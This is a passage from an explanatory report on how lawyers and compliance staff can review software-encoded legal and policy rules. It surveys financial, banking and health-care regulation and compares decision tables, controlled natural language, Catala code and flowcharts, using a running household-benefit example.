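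The standard doesn't define "general understanding". The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, concludes from this duty that algorithms should be explainable. A reasonable minimum would be that a compliance officer can describe what makes an algorithm buy or sell, what limits apply to it and how it could break the law. Someone who knows only that it "responds to market conditions" could hardly challenge a trader. The briefing also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This is a particular danger for compliance staff, who may learn how an algorithm works when it is new and never revisit it.

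ESMA gives compliance staff more say over trading limits than over the algorithm itself. One such limit, a "hard block", stops an order that exceeds a set price, value or volume. ESMA's briefing says that trading, risk management and compliance should set these limits together and that traders should not be able to override them on their own. A firm that caps orders at one million euros should apply the cap to the original order as well as to the smaller orders into which software divides it. Otherwise a mistaken order for fifty million could pass through in small pieces. A compliance officer needs no programming knowledge to ask whether the cap covers both.

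ESMA (2026) called the briefing non-binding in its announcement, but the underlying standard is law. National regulators enforce it under the EU's main law on investment services, and fines can reach 10 per cent of a firm's annual turnover. The standard also covers rules written entirely by people, because ESMA defines an algorithm as computerised instructions or rules that autonomously determine at least one feature of a trading order. By contrast, the AI Act does not currently list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, even when the software learns.

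### When a bank's rules count as a model

For fifteen years, American banks followed a supervisory letter, SR 11-7, when checking their models. The three federal banking regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes" with no such theory behind their design or use.

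The household rule would clearly fall outside this definition, as would a bank rule that rejects unsigned applications. A rule that refuses every applicant with a credit score below 620 is less clear. The score comes from a model, and if the bank chose 620 by estimating how many borrowers at each score would default, the threshold is also based on statistical theory. But the threshold produces a refusal rather than an estimate, so it probably isn't a model by itself. Anyone validating the score should still examine the threshold as part of how the bank uses the score.

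For software that does count as a model, the guidance recommends "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise to criticise it, the independence to be objective and the standing in the organisation to get changes made. Validation should normally happen before first use. Validators examine the design and assumptions, compare the outputs with what happened, and continue to monitor performance. Most of this needs modelling expertise. A compliance officer could question a model's purpose or point out that the bank is using it for customers it was never meant for, but would need a statistician to judge the estimates.

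The guidance recommends clear responsibilities, adequate documentation and an inventory of models, but does not require a signature. Regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced plans to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. For now, if a bank uses a language model to draft a plain eligibility rule, the guidance covers neither the drafting tool nor the finished rule and leaves the bank to choose suitable controls for both.

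The regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on how model guidance applied to anti-money-laundering software. New York's Part 504 requires testing whether or not a rule counts as a model, so a simple alert for cash deposits can fall outside the federal guidance and still need testing. A compliance team that uses its model inventory as a list of everything it must check would miss such alerts.

### Who may deny health care

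Health insurers often require approval before they pay for treatment. They check whether the treatment is medically necessary, a process called utilisation review, and software can do much of the sorting. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers an insurer's use of "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" in these reviews. That wording includes plain rule engines.

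Under SB 1120, the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, can determine medical necessity. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients, regulators must be able to inspect it, and the insurer must periodically review its performance and outcomes. Regulators can impose penalties for breaches, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

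The requirement that doctors decide questions of medical necessity may not apply when an insurer refuses treatment because the policy excludes it, since the dispute may concern the contract instead. A badly encoded exclusion might therefore never reach a doctor. State insurance laws also generally don't cover health plans that large employers fund themselves. Even when a doctor must sign a denial, the doctor can do so with very little review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed batches of denials without opening patients' files.

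Later state laws address this differently. A 2025 Texas law, SB 815, prohibits using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination, even in part. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity and to exercise independent medical judgement. Arizona's approach seems easier to apply because it specifies what the doctor must contribute and lets insurers use software for sorting. In Texas, an insurer has to work out when a tool that summarises a file or highlights a missing test has made part of the decision.

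Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, also require a physician or other suitable professional to review a medical necessity denial before the plan issues it. Since 2024, a committee under the plan's medical director must review the plan's policies for approving care at least once a year, and the plan may not use a policy that the committee has not approved. This requirement comes closer than SB 1120 to making clinicians responsible for the rule. But the committee approves the written policy, so a programmer could still encode it wrongly.

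WISeR, a federal pilot that began in January 2026, involves technology companies in approving certain treatments under traditional Medicare. Its terms allow only licensed clinicians to deny approval.

### One wrong number under four approaches

The household agency's mistake, "under five" instead of "under six", is useful for comparing these approaches, although none of the sector rules would apply to the agency.

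A duty like New York's would be the most likely to expose the mistake, because the agency would have to document the age threshold and test the logic. Testing one invented family with a five-year-old would be enough to reveal it. But if the testers took the expected answer from a specification that already contained the mistaken threshold of five, the test would pass and the director could sign the certificate in good faith.

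Under the EU trading approach, a compliance officer would know that the rule has an age limit and could reach someone able to stop the engine. But the officer's general understanding might not include the correct age, so they might not notice an error until families complained. The agency could then stop the refusals within minutes. The Australian employment department was slow to pause its unlawful cancellations and would have benefited from being able to stop them this quickly.

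An independent validator with legal expertise and enough standing to insist on a correction would probably find the error before release. American bank guidance describes the qualities this job needs but doesn't apply them to plain rules.

Allowing only caseworkers to issue refusals, as health laws allow only clinicians to do, would probably not expose the error. A doctor can recognise a medically absurd refusal because of years of training that did not come from the insurer's software, whereas a caseworker may have learned the benefit rule from the same system that now contains the error. Restricting refusals to professionals therefore seems well suited to medical judgement and much less suited to fixed eligibility rules.

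### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

Financial regulators have begun to question how much a person can achieve by checking individual outputs. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported that industry participants told the Bank of England in February 2026 that traditional validation and controls were under strain as generative AI and agents entered core processes. In May, Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported similar doubts from officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The article reports that regulators consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire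 process, as they would have done before generative AI.

The officials were talking about generative AI, whose mistakes can differ from case to case. Their argument is arguably stronger for written rules, because one mistake repeats in every affected case. Someone responsible for the whole household benefit process would have to answer for how the law was read and encoded, as well as for the data and the reviews. In the Australian case, such a person would at least have had a reason to bring the policy staff and the lawyers together.

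These remarks don't release a bank from any legal duty to provide human review. Naming a responsible person also doesn't ensure that errors are found. Robinhood Crypto, for example, certified its entire monitoring programme while its threshold was too high. Whoever accepts responsibility for a process needs test results, records of changes and reviewers who can read the rules, and the power to delay a release when any of these is missing.

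## Ways of showing rules to people who do not program

Reviewers notice different mistakes in a rule depending on how it is written. Rules can be shown to them as decision tables, controlled natural language, code placed beside the legal text it implements, or flowcharts. The main experiment comparing such formats favoured decision tables, but its participants were business students. There is very little evidence on how well practising lawyers or compliance officers find errors in any of the four formats.

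### Decision tables

In a decision table, each row gives a combination of conditions and its result. The household rule takes five rows:

| Row | Savings (euros) | Monthly income (euros) | Child under six or person over 65 | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 10,000 | – | – | No |
| 2 | 10,000 or less | Under 1,500 | – | Yes |
| 3 | 10,000 or less | 1,500 to under 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 10,000 or less | 1,500 to under 2,000 | No | No |
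| 5 | 10,000 or less | 2,000 or more | – | No |

A dash means the column does not matter for that row. The family with an income of 1,800 euros, a four-year-old and 3,000 euros in savings fits row 3, so it qualifies.

The table makes one choice of interpretation easy to see. In the original sentence, a reader could just about argue that "unless its savings exceed 10,000 euros" limits only the second route to the benefit, for families with young children or older people. Row 1 applies the savings limit to everyone, whatever their income. A lawyer who reads the law differently can object to that row.

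The fourth column is more dangerous because it contains only "yes" or "no", which another piece of logic works out from people's ages. If a programmer writes "under five" in that logic, the heading here will still read "child under six" and all five rows will still look right. The heading is only a label, so a reviewer who approves this table has not checked the age limit.

The Object Management Group maintains a standard for such tables called Decision Model and Notation (DMN). Vandevelde, Aerts and Vennekens (2021), in *Tackling the DM Challenges with cDMN*, explain that a DMN model combines tables, which hold the detailed logic, with a diagram of the facts and other decisions that each decision depends on. In a diagram of the household benefit, a box for "child under six or person over 65" would sit between people's ages and the final decision. A reviewer who looks at the diagram first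 will know to ask for that second piece of logic.

Simple Decision Model and Notation (DMN) tables use a small language called S-FEEL, which covers single values, ranges, comparisons and arithmetic, and domain experts can generally read it. But S-FEEL cannot check a list of household members for a child under six. The full language, FEEL, is more powerful, but Vandevelde and colleagues consider it unsuitable for domain experts without a specialist's help. They also examined 24 modelling puzzles that had no straightforward solution in DMN. More than half involved counting or adding things up, and a third involved a statement about every member of a group. Benefit and tax rules routinely do both, so an agency can easily end up with a readable main table that depends on expressions its lawyers cannot read.

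### What happens when several rows match

Every DMN table has a "hit policy", which settles what happens when more than one row fits the facts. The household table above uses the policy called Unique, under which no two rows may ever fit the same family. Many people would write a shorter version:

| Row | Savings (euros) | Monthly income (euros) | Child under six or person over 65 | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
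| 1 | Over 10,000 | – | – | No |
| 2 | – | Under 1,500 | – | Yes |
| 3 | – | Under 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | – | – | – | No |

Take a childless couple in their forties with an income of 1,200 euros and savings of 50,000 euros. Rows 1, 2 and 4 all fit them, and the result depends on the hit policy:

- Under Unique, the table is invalid because its rows overlap.
- Under First, the highest matching row decides, so row 1 refuses the couple. If somebody swapped rows 1 and 2, the couple would qualify, although no number in the table had changed.
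- Under Any, several rows may match as long as they give the same result. Rows 1 and 2 disagree, so the table is invalid.
- Under Collect, the engine returns a list of every matching result, here "no, yes, no". That is useless for deciding eligibility but would suit a table of documents that a family has to send in.
- Under C+, the engine adds the results together. An agency could use this to pay one supplement for a young child and another for an older person.

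The hit policy usually appears as a letter or two in the corner of the table, which a lawyer seeing DMN for the first time could easily overlook. Unique is the safest choice for domain reviewers because they can check each row on its own. With First, they have to remember rows 1 and 2 to know what row 3 does, and a real table may have sixty rows.

When no row fits a family, the engine returns an empty value unless the table's author has set a default result. People normally take an empty value as a sign of a mistake in the table. Defaults deserve a reviewer's attention because, if the default is "No", a family that the author forgot about gets a refusal that looks like any other. Software can search a table for missing rows, but somebody still has to decide what the law requires for the families they would cover.

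### Controlled natural language

A controlled natural language is a restricted form of English, Dutch or another language that a computer can execute. The best-documented example in government is RegelSpraak, which the Dutch Tax Administration developed for tax rules. In a simplified English version of its style, the household rule might read:

> A household qualifies if it satisfies all of the following conditions:
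>
> - its savings are not more than 10,000 euros
> - it satisfies at least one of the following conditions:
>   - its monthly income is less than 1,500 euros
>   - it satisfies all of the following conditions:
>     - its monthly income is less than 2,000 euros
>     - the age of its youngest child is less than 6, or the age of its oldest member is greater than 65

A reviewer can see every number here, so anyone comparing the rule with the law would notice "less than 5". Phrases such as "all of" and "at least one of" also show how the conditions combine, which a string of "and" and "or" often leaves unclear.

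The reviewer could still miss how the new version changes "unless". The original rule gives the benefit and then takes it away from families with large savings, while the new version makes low savings a condition of getting it. The two are equivalent when a family's savings are known. If a family has left the savings question blank, the first version suggests paying the benefit until somebody finds that the savings are too large, and the second suggests refusing it until somebody shows that they are not. The reviewer cannot tell from the sentences which of these the engine will do. The foundling in the British Nationality Act program presents the same kind of problem.

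Corsius, Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues (2021), in *RegelSpraak*, describe how a small team developed RegelSpraak, starting in 2007 with the Object Management Group's business rules standard. The team found that the standard did not supply a complete set of expressions, and then tried RuleSpeak, a set of guidelines for writing rules in plain language. Lawyers and IT staff could discuss RuleSpeak sentences easily, but the guidelines left writers too much freedom for a computer to process the results. So the team fixed the permitted sentence patterns, all built on the form "result if conditions". In one early job, the team converted more than 2,300 existing rules from spreadsheets, partly by software and partly by hand. It did not write rules directly from legislation until a later trial on health insurance law.

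Tax experts, rule analysts and IT developers now start by going through new legislation together, labelling its legal concepts and drawing up test cases. Each test case pairs facts with the result the rules should give. The rule analysts then write the RegelSpraak rules, often in a tool called ALEF, the Agile Law Execution Factory. A tax expert checks whether the rules produce the right results in the test cases. ALEF then generates code for Blaze, a commercial rule engine, and the team runs the test cases again before other tax systems start using the rules. Tax experts contribute mostly at the beginning and in testing, and they don't usually write the rules, even though the rules look like Dutch.

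A case study by JetBrains, whose software the tax administration used to build ALEF, includes an English translation of a real rule that calculates the tax due in the first income bracket. A patient reader can follow most of it, but one condition is that "applying table 2.10a is equal to 'no'". According to JetBrains, this checks whether the taxpayer was born after 1946. A Dutch income tax specialist might recognise the table number, but a lawyer from another field could read the condition without learning that it concerns age.

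*RegelSpraak*, a profile by the computational law research project COHUBICOL, explains that the exact meaning of a RegelSpraak sentence depends on the software that converts it into code, so a reader who knows only Dutch has to trust that the code matches the sentence's ordinary meaning. When COHUBICOL wrote the profile, the tax administration had published neither the rules it was using nor a full technical specification of the language, and COHUBICOL found no published outside check of the experts' assessments. Corsius and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the knowledge about what makes a good rule was still in employees' heads.

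Logical English applies the same idea to logic programming. Lawyers read and write sentences in restricted English, and software connects them to a logic program. Its author, Kowalski, also worked on the British Nationality Act program. *Legal linguistic templates and the tension between legal knowledge representation and reasoning* (2023) notes that Logical English makes lawyers less dependent on programmers, but that tools for checking whether the logic correctly represents the law are still lacking.

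### Code beside the legal text

Catala, the French-designed language mentioned earlier in connection with US tax law, takes a different approach. Each passage of law appears unchanged, followed immediately by the code that carries it out. In a simplified version of its notation, the household rule has two passages:

> A household qualifies if its monthly income is below 1,500 euros, or if its monthly income is below 2,000 euros and it includes a child under six or a person over 65,

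```
label general_rule
rule household_qualifies under condition
  monthly_income < 1,500 euros
  or (monthly_income < 2,000 euros
      and (age_of_youngest_child < 6
           or age_of_oldest_person > 65))
consequence fulfilled
```

> unless its savings exceed 10,000 euros.

```
exception general_rule
rule household_qualifies under condition
  savings > 10,000 euros
consequence not fulfilled
```

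This layout is probably the best for catching "under five", since the wrong number would be a few lines below the right one. Reviewers can also see questions that the other forms tend to hide, such as whether somebody aged 65 and a half is "over 65". If the agency stores ages in whole years, the code excludes that person until their sixty-sixth birthday, and a lawyer might well think the law does not. Merigoux and colleagues had to settle similar points in the US tax code. They set "2 years" at 730 days, following a regulation that defines a year as 365 days, and made it explicit that the periods of owning a home and living in it need not overlap.

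Catala expresses a general rule and its exceptions roughly as lawyers write them. A yes-or-no condition such as "household qualifies" starts out false. The general rule makes it true for families that meet the income test, and an exception makes it false again for those with large savings. The line "exception general_rule" gives the exception priority over the general rule. An exception can itself have exceptions, and it can appear many pages after the rule it changes, as it often does in legislation.

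If the programmer forgets that line, the couple with an income of 1,200 euros and savings of 50,000 euros will meet the conditions of both rules, one giving "yes" and the other "no". Catala then stops with an error. This is much better than silently applying whichever rule comes first, but the error appears only when somebody runs the program on such a couple, and most families would not trigger it.

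Keeping an encoded rule close to the legal text helps lawyers. As *Legal linguistic templates* argues, the further an encoding moves from the original wording, the harder it is to validate. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a project that applied a similar principle to European data protection law. The project preferred a rule that follows one article, with any other relevant provisions in separate sub-rules, over a complicated rule assembled from several articles.

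Catala has also handled real legislation. Merigoux and colleagues encoded the whole French family benefits calculation, which draws on 27 articles of the Social Security Code, in about 1,500 lines including the legal text. When they compared their version with OpenFisca, an open-source program for the same benefits, they found that OpenFisca applied an income cap that the law does not impose on families with one child in the overseas territories. This is good evidence that working through a law article by article exposes errors, but weaker evidence that reviewers would find them, since the people who found this one had written the code.

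The side-by-side layout also has weaknesses. A name such as `age_of_youngest_child`, like a column heading, may stand for a calculation that is defined elsewhere. A reviewer who checks only the first passage against its code will find a perfect match but miss the savings limit. Exceptions are easy to find in a rule of two passages, but harder to find among the 83 definitions and rules for French family benefits.

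### Flowcharts

A flowchart turns the rule into a series of questions:

```
Savings over 10,000 euros?
 ├─ yes: does not qualify
 └─ no: Income below 1,500 euros?
     ├─ yes: qualifies
     └─ no: Income below 2,000 euros?
         ├─ no: does not qualify
         └─ yes: Child under six?
             ├─ yes: qualifies
             └─ no: Person over 65?
                 ├─ yes: qualifies
                 └─ no: does not qualify
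```

Almost anyone can use this chart without training. A caseworker with a family's file can start at the top, answer each question and reach a result. A wrong age limit is visible because the limit has its own box. The chart also shows that age matters only for families with an income between 1,500 and 2,000 euros.

The chart is less useful for comparing the rule with the law. The savings limit comes last in the sentence but first in the chart, and a reader has to trace several branches to confirm that the two agree. The comparison is harder for larger rules. If the agency added a condition that affected every family, such as a different income limit for each region, the person drawing the chart would have to repeat most of it for each region. Someone correcting the chart later could then change some copies of a box and miss others.

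The chart may also differ from the rule the software applies. Someone may have drawn it for a presentation two years ago, and programmers may have changed the software since. A reviewer should ask whether the engine runs the chart directly, whether software generated the chart from the code, or whether a person drew it by hand. Approving a hand-drawn chart gives little assurance about what the software does.

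### Experiments on reading rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) is the most relevant comparison of formats. According to the summary in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), participants used decision tables, decision trees (which resemble flowcharts) and written rules to classify a case, check whether a statement was consistent with a model, and judge whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured participants' accuracy, time and confidence in their answers. The results favoured decision tables in which only one row can apply to a case.

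The participants were all business students with no experience of any of the formats, and the models had only two possible outcomes. The household rule also has two outcomes, so the limit on outcomes matters less here than the choice of tasks. Classifying a case resembles a caseworker's work. Judging whether two models are equivalent is closer to rule review, but a lawyer has to compare a model with a statute, which is usually longer and vaguer than another model.

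Piltaver and colleagues then studied trees in more detail, putting 98 questions about trees with up to eleven end points to 69 people, from novices to experts in data mining. The number of end points mattered less than the depth of the branch a person had to follow to answer. In the household flowchart, one answer is enough to refuse a family with large savings, but deciding on a family with a seven-year-old may take five. If the findings carry over, reviewers will make the most mistakes about the families at the bottom of the chart, whose legal position is also the most complicated.

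The evidence for controlled language is much thinner. In *RuleCNL*, Feuto Njonko, Cardey and colleagues (2014) tested a restricted form of English and French on about 50 real business rules from two organisations, one of them in banking and insurance. The four participants were two business experts with no background in formal notations and two business users who also knew information technology. Both pairs could at first express 84 per cent of the rules in RuleCNL. The business experts reported understanding 90 per cent of the finished rules, and the other pair reported understanding all of them.

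Those percentages record whether people felt they understood, and the experiment did not test whether they did. Feuto Njonko and colleagues also decided not to measure readability separately, because they assumed that people read RuleCNL just as they read ordinary language. The Dutch condition about table 2.10a shows why that assumption is doubtful.

The Catala team's test is more informative because it included a planted error. Merigoux and colleagues recruited 18 law students in Paris (an earlier version of the paper gives 15), none of whom had programmed before. During a two-hour video call, the students were introduced to the project and briefed on the US tax provision on home sales. They read the Catala code for ten minutes and filled in a questionnaire, then questioned Catala's designers for 15 minutes and filled it in again. The questionnaire asked whether they understood the project,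 could read the code "without getting a headache", could understand it, could link it to the law, and could certify that it did exactly what the law says and nothing more.

Answers became much more positive after the question session, but many students still answered no to the question about certification. The designers suspect, plausibly, that French students did not know US tax law well enough to certify anything. Only two of the seven students who answered yes noticed that the designers had reversed one comparison in the code, putting "greater than or equal to" where "less than or equal to" belonged.

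Merigoux and colleagues call this result very encouraging after a two-hour crash course, while accepting that the study lacks scientific rigour. Spotting the error at all was impressive for people who had never seen code. But an organisation that wants a lawyer's signature should worry more about the other five students, who were willing to certify code with a reversed comparison. The question was also badly designed, since it asked both whether students could certify the code and, if not, what was wrong with it, and two students apparently said yes but also found the bug.

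A reversed comparison is a serious error, but it can be easy to catch in other ways. If somebody reversed the savings test in the household rule, the engine would reject families with little money and pay those with a lot. Testing the rule on one ordinary family would reveal the problem in seconds.

Work with practising specialists has so far produced mostly opinions. In *Eiger* (2022), advisers on international tax rules attended sessions where they worked through regulations and code. One felt comfortable with the approach by the second session, and another would consider showing clients the code for calculations. A participant also pointed out that explanatory text in the regulation had no counterpart in the code, so an adviser would still have to communicate it another way. In the PROLEG project, legal experts checked if-then rules against data protection law, looking for changes in structure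 and for rules that had become too broad or too narrow. Neither project compared different forms of the same rule.

*Legal linguistic templates* proposed an experiment in which legal experts would compare tools on correctness, transparency, comprehensibility and support for several interpretations. Its author selected candidate tools from 313 publications but had not run the experiment. More recently, Ali, Sileno and van Engers, in *A Systematic Approach to Assess Languages Proposed for Rules as Code* (2025), presented a framework that also covers what makes organisations adopt a language, and applied it to RegelSpraak as an example.

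One reason for the shortage may be that the answer depends so much on the reader. Sileno and Marino, in *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs*, compare notations to foreign languages, since an Italian speaker will find French easier than Dutch and a German speaker will find the opposite. A tax accountant who works in spreadsheets may do best with tables, while a litigator may prefer sentences. An organisation could find this out with a small test, by planting a few errors in each form and seeing which ones its reviewers catch.

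### Whether readable code misleads

Some legal scholars think that making code look like ordinary language is a mistake in itself. Diver, in a study with McBride, calls human-readable code a "mirage". People can interpret a legal rule before acting on it, whereas a computer applies an encoded rule immediately and in one fixed sense. If the two are worded alike, readers may not notice this difference.

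For example, the word "household" can mean different things in a statute and in a rule engine. Under the statute, a lawyer can argue that a student who comes home every weekend belongs to the household, and a tribunal can agree. The rule engine counts only the people on a certain list. The sentence "A household qualifies if..." reads the same in both, so a reviewer may approve it with the legal meaning in mind.

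Diver also worries that people might believe anything can be encoded because the language looks so natural, or might start to leave out of the law whatever the language can't express. The chapter suggests that encoded rules should perhaps look more technical, so that everyone recognises them as tools for carrying out the law and as one interpretation of it.

The designers of these languages accept part of this. Merigoux, Catala's lead designer, agrees that programs cannot tolerate ambiguity and links this to the rigid "ruleishness" that Diver describes. The Catala team responds by limiting the language to areas such as tax and family benefits, where the law leaves little to judgement, and by keeping the original text on the page. They expect lawyers to watch the code being written and review it, but not to write it. Meessen (2023), in *On Normative Arrows and Comparing Tax Automation Systems*,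 is less confident that the choice of area solves the problem. Meessen argues that automating any legal norm involves compromises, even in tax and benefits law, which is supposed to lose the least when translated into code.

Supporters of rules as code reply, more practically, that governments already automate their laws, so the alternative to readable code is usually unreadable code. One example is the French income tax program, which only a handful of experts could audit.

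For reviewers inside an organisation, this reply seems right. A lawyer who cannot read the rule won't be misled by its wording, but won't find the wrong age limit either. Diver's warning matters more when an agency shows encoded rules to the public or treats them as the law, because a family reading "household" on a website cannot know about the list. The warning also suggests an easy precaution for internal reviews, which is to supply every encoded rule with definitions of its terms that explain where the computer gets each fact, and to have the reviewer approve those definitions along with the rule.

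### Choosing a form for the task

A lawyer checking an encoded rule against its source text will usually do best with the two side by side. Catala is built for this, but an agency that uses another language can get much of the benefit by printing each rule under the paragraph it implements. Rules written in controlled language also work well next to the source text, especially for lawyers who find symbols off-putting. In either case, the reviewer should look for exceptions elsewhere in the law before approving a passage.

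A decision table is the better choice for checking combinations of conditions, such as whether a low income outweighs high savings. Where possible, it should use the Unique policy, which allows no more than one row to match any case. The reviewer should also see the logic behind any column that contains only "yes" or "no". Tables also suit rules with many thresholds, because an accountant can check a column of numbers against the official rates.

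Caseworkers who need to apply a rule or explain a refusal will probably prefer a short flowchart. For long rules, a record of the steps followed in one family's case is easier to follow than a chart of every possible path. Catala can produce such a record when it runs a test case, and it links each step to the passage of law that the step is based on.

Many organisations will want more than one form. A lawyer might read the household rule beside the statute while a benefits specialist goes through the table. This is safe only if software generates both versions from the same encoded rule. If people maintain them by hand, someone will eventually correct "under five" in the table but not in the code.

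## Turning a legal or policy text into rules with experts taking part

Every encoded rule depends on earlier decisions about what the source text means. Merigoux and colleagues interviewed lawyers and programmers in a prominent French administration about how they make those decisions. The legal department is supposed to write a detailed specification in ordinary language, which the IT department turns into code, often without going back to the statute. But the specification leaves so much unclear that programmers spend hours on the phone to the lawyers. Unless somebody writes down the answers, a later reviewer can't tell which parts of the program are based on those calls rather than on the law.

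The alternative is to involve the legal expert from start to finish. For the household benefit, a small team would be enough: a lawyer, a programmer, and a benefits specialist who knows how caseworkers handle claims.

| Step | Who does the work | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the provisions | Lawyer | Benefits specialist |
| Agree a vocabulary | All three together | All three |
| List the ambiguities | Each of them separately, then together | Nobody yet |
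| Decide each ambiguity | Lawyer, with advice from the others | A lawyer with authority to commit the agency |
| Record the decision | Benefits specialist | The person who decided |
| Encode the rule | Programmer, with the lawyer watching | Lawyer |
| Read the rule back | Lawyer, or a second domain reviewer | Lawyer and programmer |

KCBR's *Uitvoeringsgericht wetgeven* (2024), a Dutch guide to making laws that agencies can carry out, follows a similar order. Interpretations are validated before they are modelled, and the team then simulates the task and adjusts the result. Settling interpretations first is sensible because people can easily mistake a reading already running in software for the law.

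### Provisions and vocabulary

The Dutch government's rules site, regels.overheid.nl, starts with the task the rules are for, because the task determines which sources matter. If the task is to decide whether a household qualifies in a given month, the lawyer can leave out the provisions on payment dates but needs the article that defines "income", any other law that article refers to, and the agency's internal instructions. Those instructions have less authority than the law, but caseworkers may have followed them for years.

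Some provisions should stay out of the engine. Catala's designers limit it to areas such as tax and family benefits. In Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne University's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, Huttner, the lawyer who helped design the language, says she opposes translating law into code on principle. She makes an exception for calculations, because nobody could work out income tax for 65 million people by hand.

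The team then agrees on a name and a definition for each thing the rule mentions. For "savings", the team must decide whether a pension fund counts, and for "monthly income", how to treat pay that varies from month to month. One word may need two names if it has two meanings. Huttner's example is "child", which can have different definitions in different parts of the same law. Catala programs then use a separate variable for each meaning. Starting with narrow terms is also safer. The household team could combine "child under six" and "person over 65" into one term, but would have to separate them if a reform changed only one of the ages.

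### Finding the ambiguities

Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, distinguishes three sources of ambiguity. The grammar of a sentence may allow two readings, separate articles may conflict or leave it unclear which applies first, or lawmakers may have left a concept open on purpose. Merigoux considers the first two relatively simple to fix by making the text more precise. That is true for a legislature, but an agency can't amend the law, so it has to choose a reading.

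The household rule is grammatically ambiguous. The decision table shown earlier applies the savings limit to every household, but "unless its savings exceed 10,000 euros" could also apply only to the second half of the sentence. In that case, a household with an income below 1,500 euros would qualify however much it has saved.

A couple without children who have an income of 1,200 euros and savings of 12,000 euros would get nothing if the limit covers the whole sentence, but would qualify if it covers only the second half. The two readings give different results only for households with an income below 1,500 euros and savings above 10,000 euros. The family with the four-year-old qualifies under both, so a team that discusses only that family could miss the problem.

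Programmers also make assumptions that don't come from any particular word in the text. In one of Merigoux's examples, a programmer encoding a social benefit assumes that each child belongs to one household, until the lawyer asks about parents who share custody. The household rule has the same gap. If a four-year-old spends alternate weeks with each parent, the team has to decide whether both households include a child under six.

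Even experts who know a legal text well can find parts of it hard to interpret. According to Communications of the ACM, Jonathan Protzenko, one of Catala's designers, and the law professor Sarah Lawsky spent hours debating one fine point in a text that Lawsky teaches every year. A lawyer can leave such points unresolved until a client's case raises one, but a programmer needs an answer for every possible household before release.

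### Who may decide

If anyone on the team can describe a household whose result depends on a choice, a lawyer who can commit the agency should make that choice. The programmer can choose variable names, and the order of calculations when it doesn't affect the answer. The benefits specialist can choose which bank document proves a family's savings, unless the law prescribes one.

Sometimes the law permits several answers. If it does not specify the period for averaging an irregular income, the lawyer can confirm that three months and twelve months are both lawful, but choosing between them is a policy decision. The official responsible for the benefit should make that choice and sign for it. The confusion between policy staff and lawyers in the Australian case is a good reason to name one person as responsible for each decision.

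When the source text is an organisation's own policy, the policy's owner can rewrite a faulty sentence. A bank whose lending policy has a clause like the savings limit shouldn't spend a week interpreting it. If the fault is in a law, the team should report it to whoever can amend the law, as Huttner says the Catala team did with inconsistencies it found.

A court may later disagree with the agency's decision. Merigoux suggests that a special court could rule on hypothetical cases before software that applies a law goes live. This would be difficult in some legal systems, such as Australia's, where the constitution allows federal courts to hear a matter only if somebody's immediate right, duty or liability is at stake. Until a real case reaches a court, the couple with 12,000 euros in savings depends on the agency's lawyer having taken their side of the argument seriously.

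### The interpretation record

People who encode laws often make small choices without noticing. *Rules, Computation and Politics* examined the program that calculates the French housing benefit. The researchers could not obtain its source code, so they simulated the program from the wording of the law and met the ministry officials who write that law. They identified three types of these choices, which they call imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization".

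An interpretation record can't capture a choice that nobody has noticed, but it keeps the noticed ones from disappearing. For the savings clause, an entry might look like this (the names and dates are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source text | Household benefit rule, final clause: "unless its savings exceed 10,000 euros" |
| Question | Does the clause limit the whole sentence, or only the part about households with a child under six or a person over 65? |
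| Case that separates the readings | Couple without children, income 1,200 euros, savings 12,000 euros. Whole sentence: does not qualify. Second half only: qualifies. |
| Decision | The clause limits the whole sentence. |
| Reasons | A comma separates the clause from both halves. The other reading would pay a household with an income of 1,400 euros and savings of 500,000, but refuse one with an income of 1,600 euros, a baby and savings of 10,001. |
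| Best argument against | The clause directly follows the second half. Lawmakers may have wanted to pay the poorest households without checking their savings. |
| Authorities checked | No court decision found. The explanatory notes do not discuss the point. |
| Decided by | A. Jansen, senior benefits lawyer, 12 May 2026 |
| Encoded in | The savings exception to the general rule |
| Reopen if | A court rules on the clause, a family challenges it, or lawmakers amend it. |

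The most useful field is probably the case where the readings give different results. A programmer can run it, and a reviewer who joins the agency five years later can use it to check in a minute whether the software still follows the decision. The argument against the decision is also worth recording, because a lawyer answering a complaint from the couple will need to know whether the agency considered it.

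The researchers behind Catala keep something similar next to the code. Where a text is unclear, they add a note that explains the difficulty and cites sources, and they let whoever uses the program choose a reading. That makes sense for researchers who claim no authority over the law, but an agency has to treat like families alike, so it can't let each caseworker choose. The affected group here is small and easy to define, so if the agency's lawyers haven't decided by the release date, the engine can send those households' cases to one official and process the rest.

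### Terms to leave to human judgement

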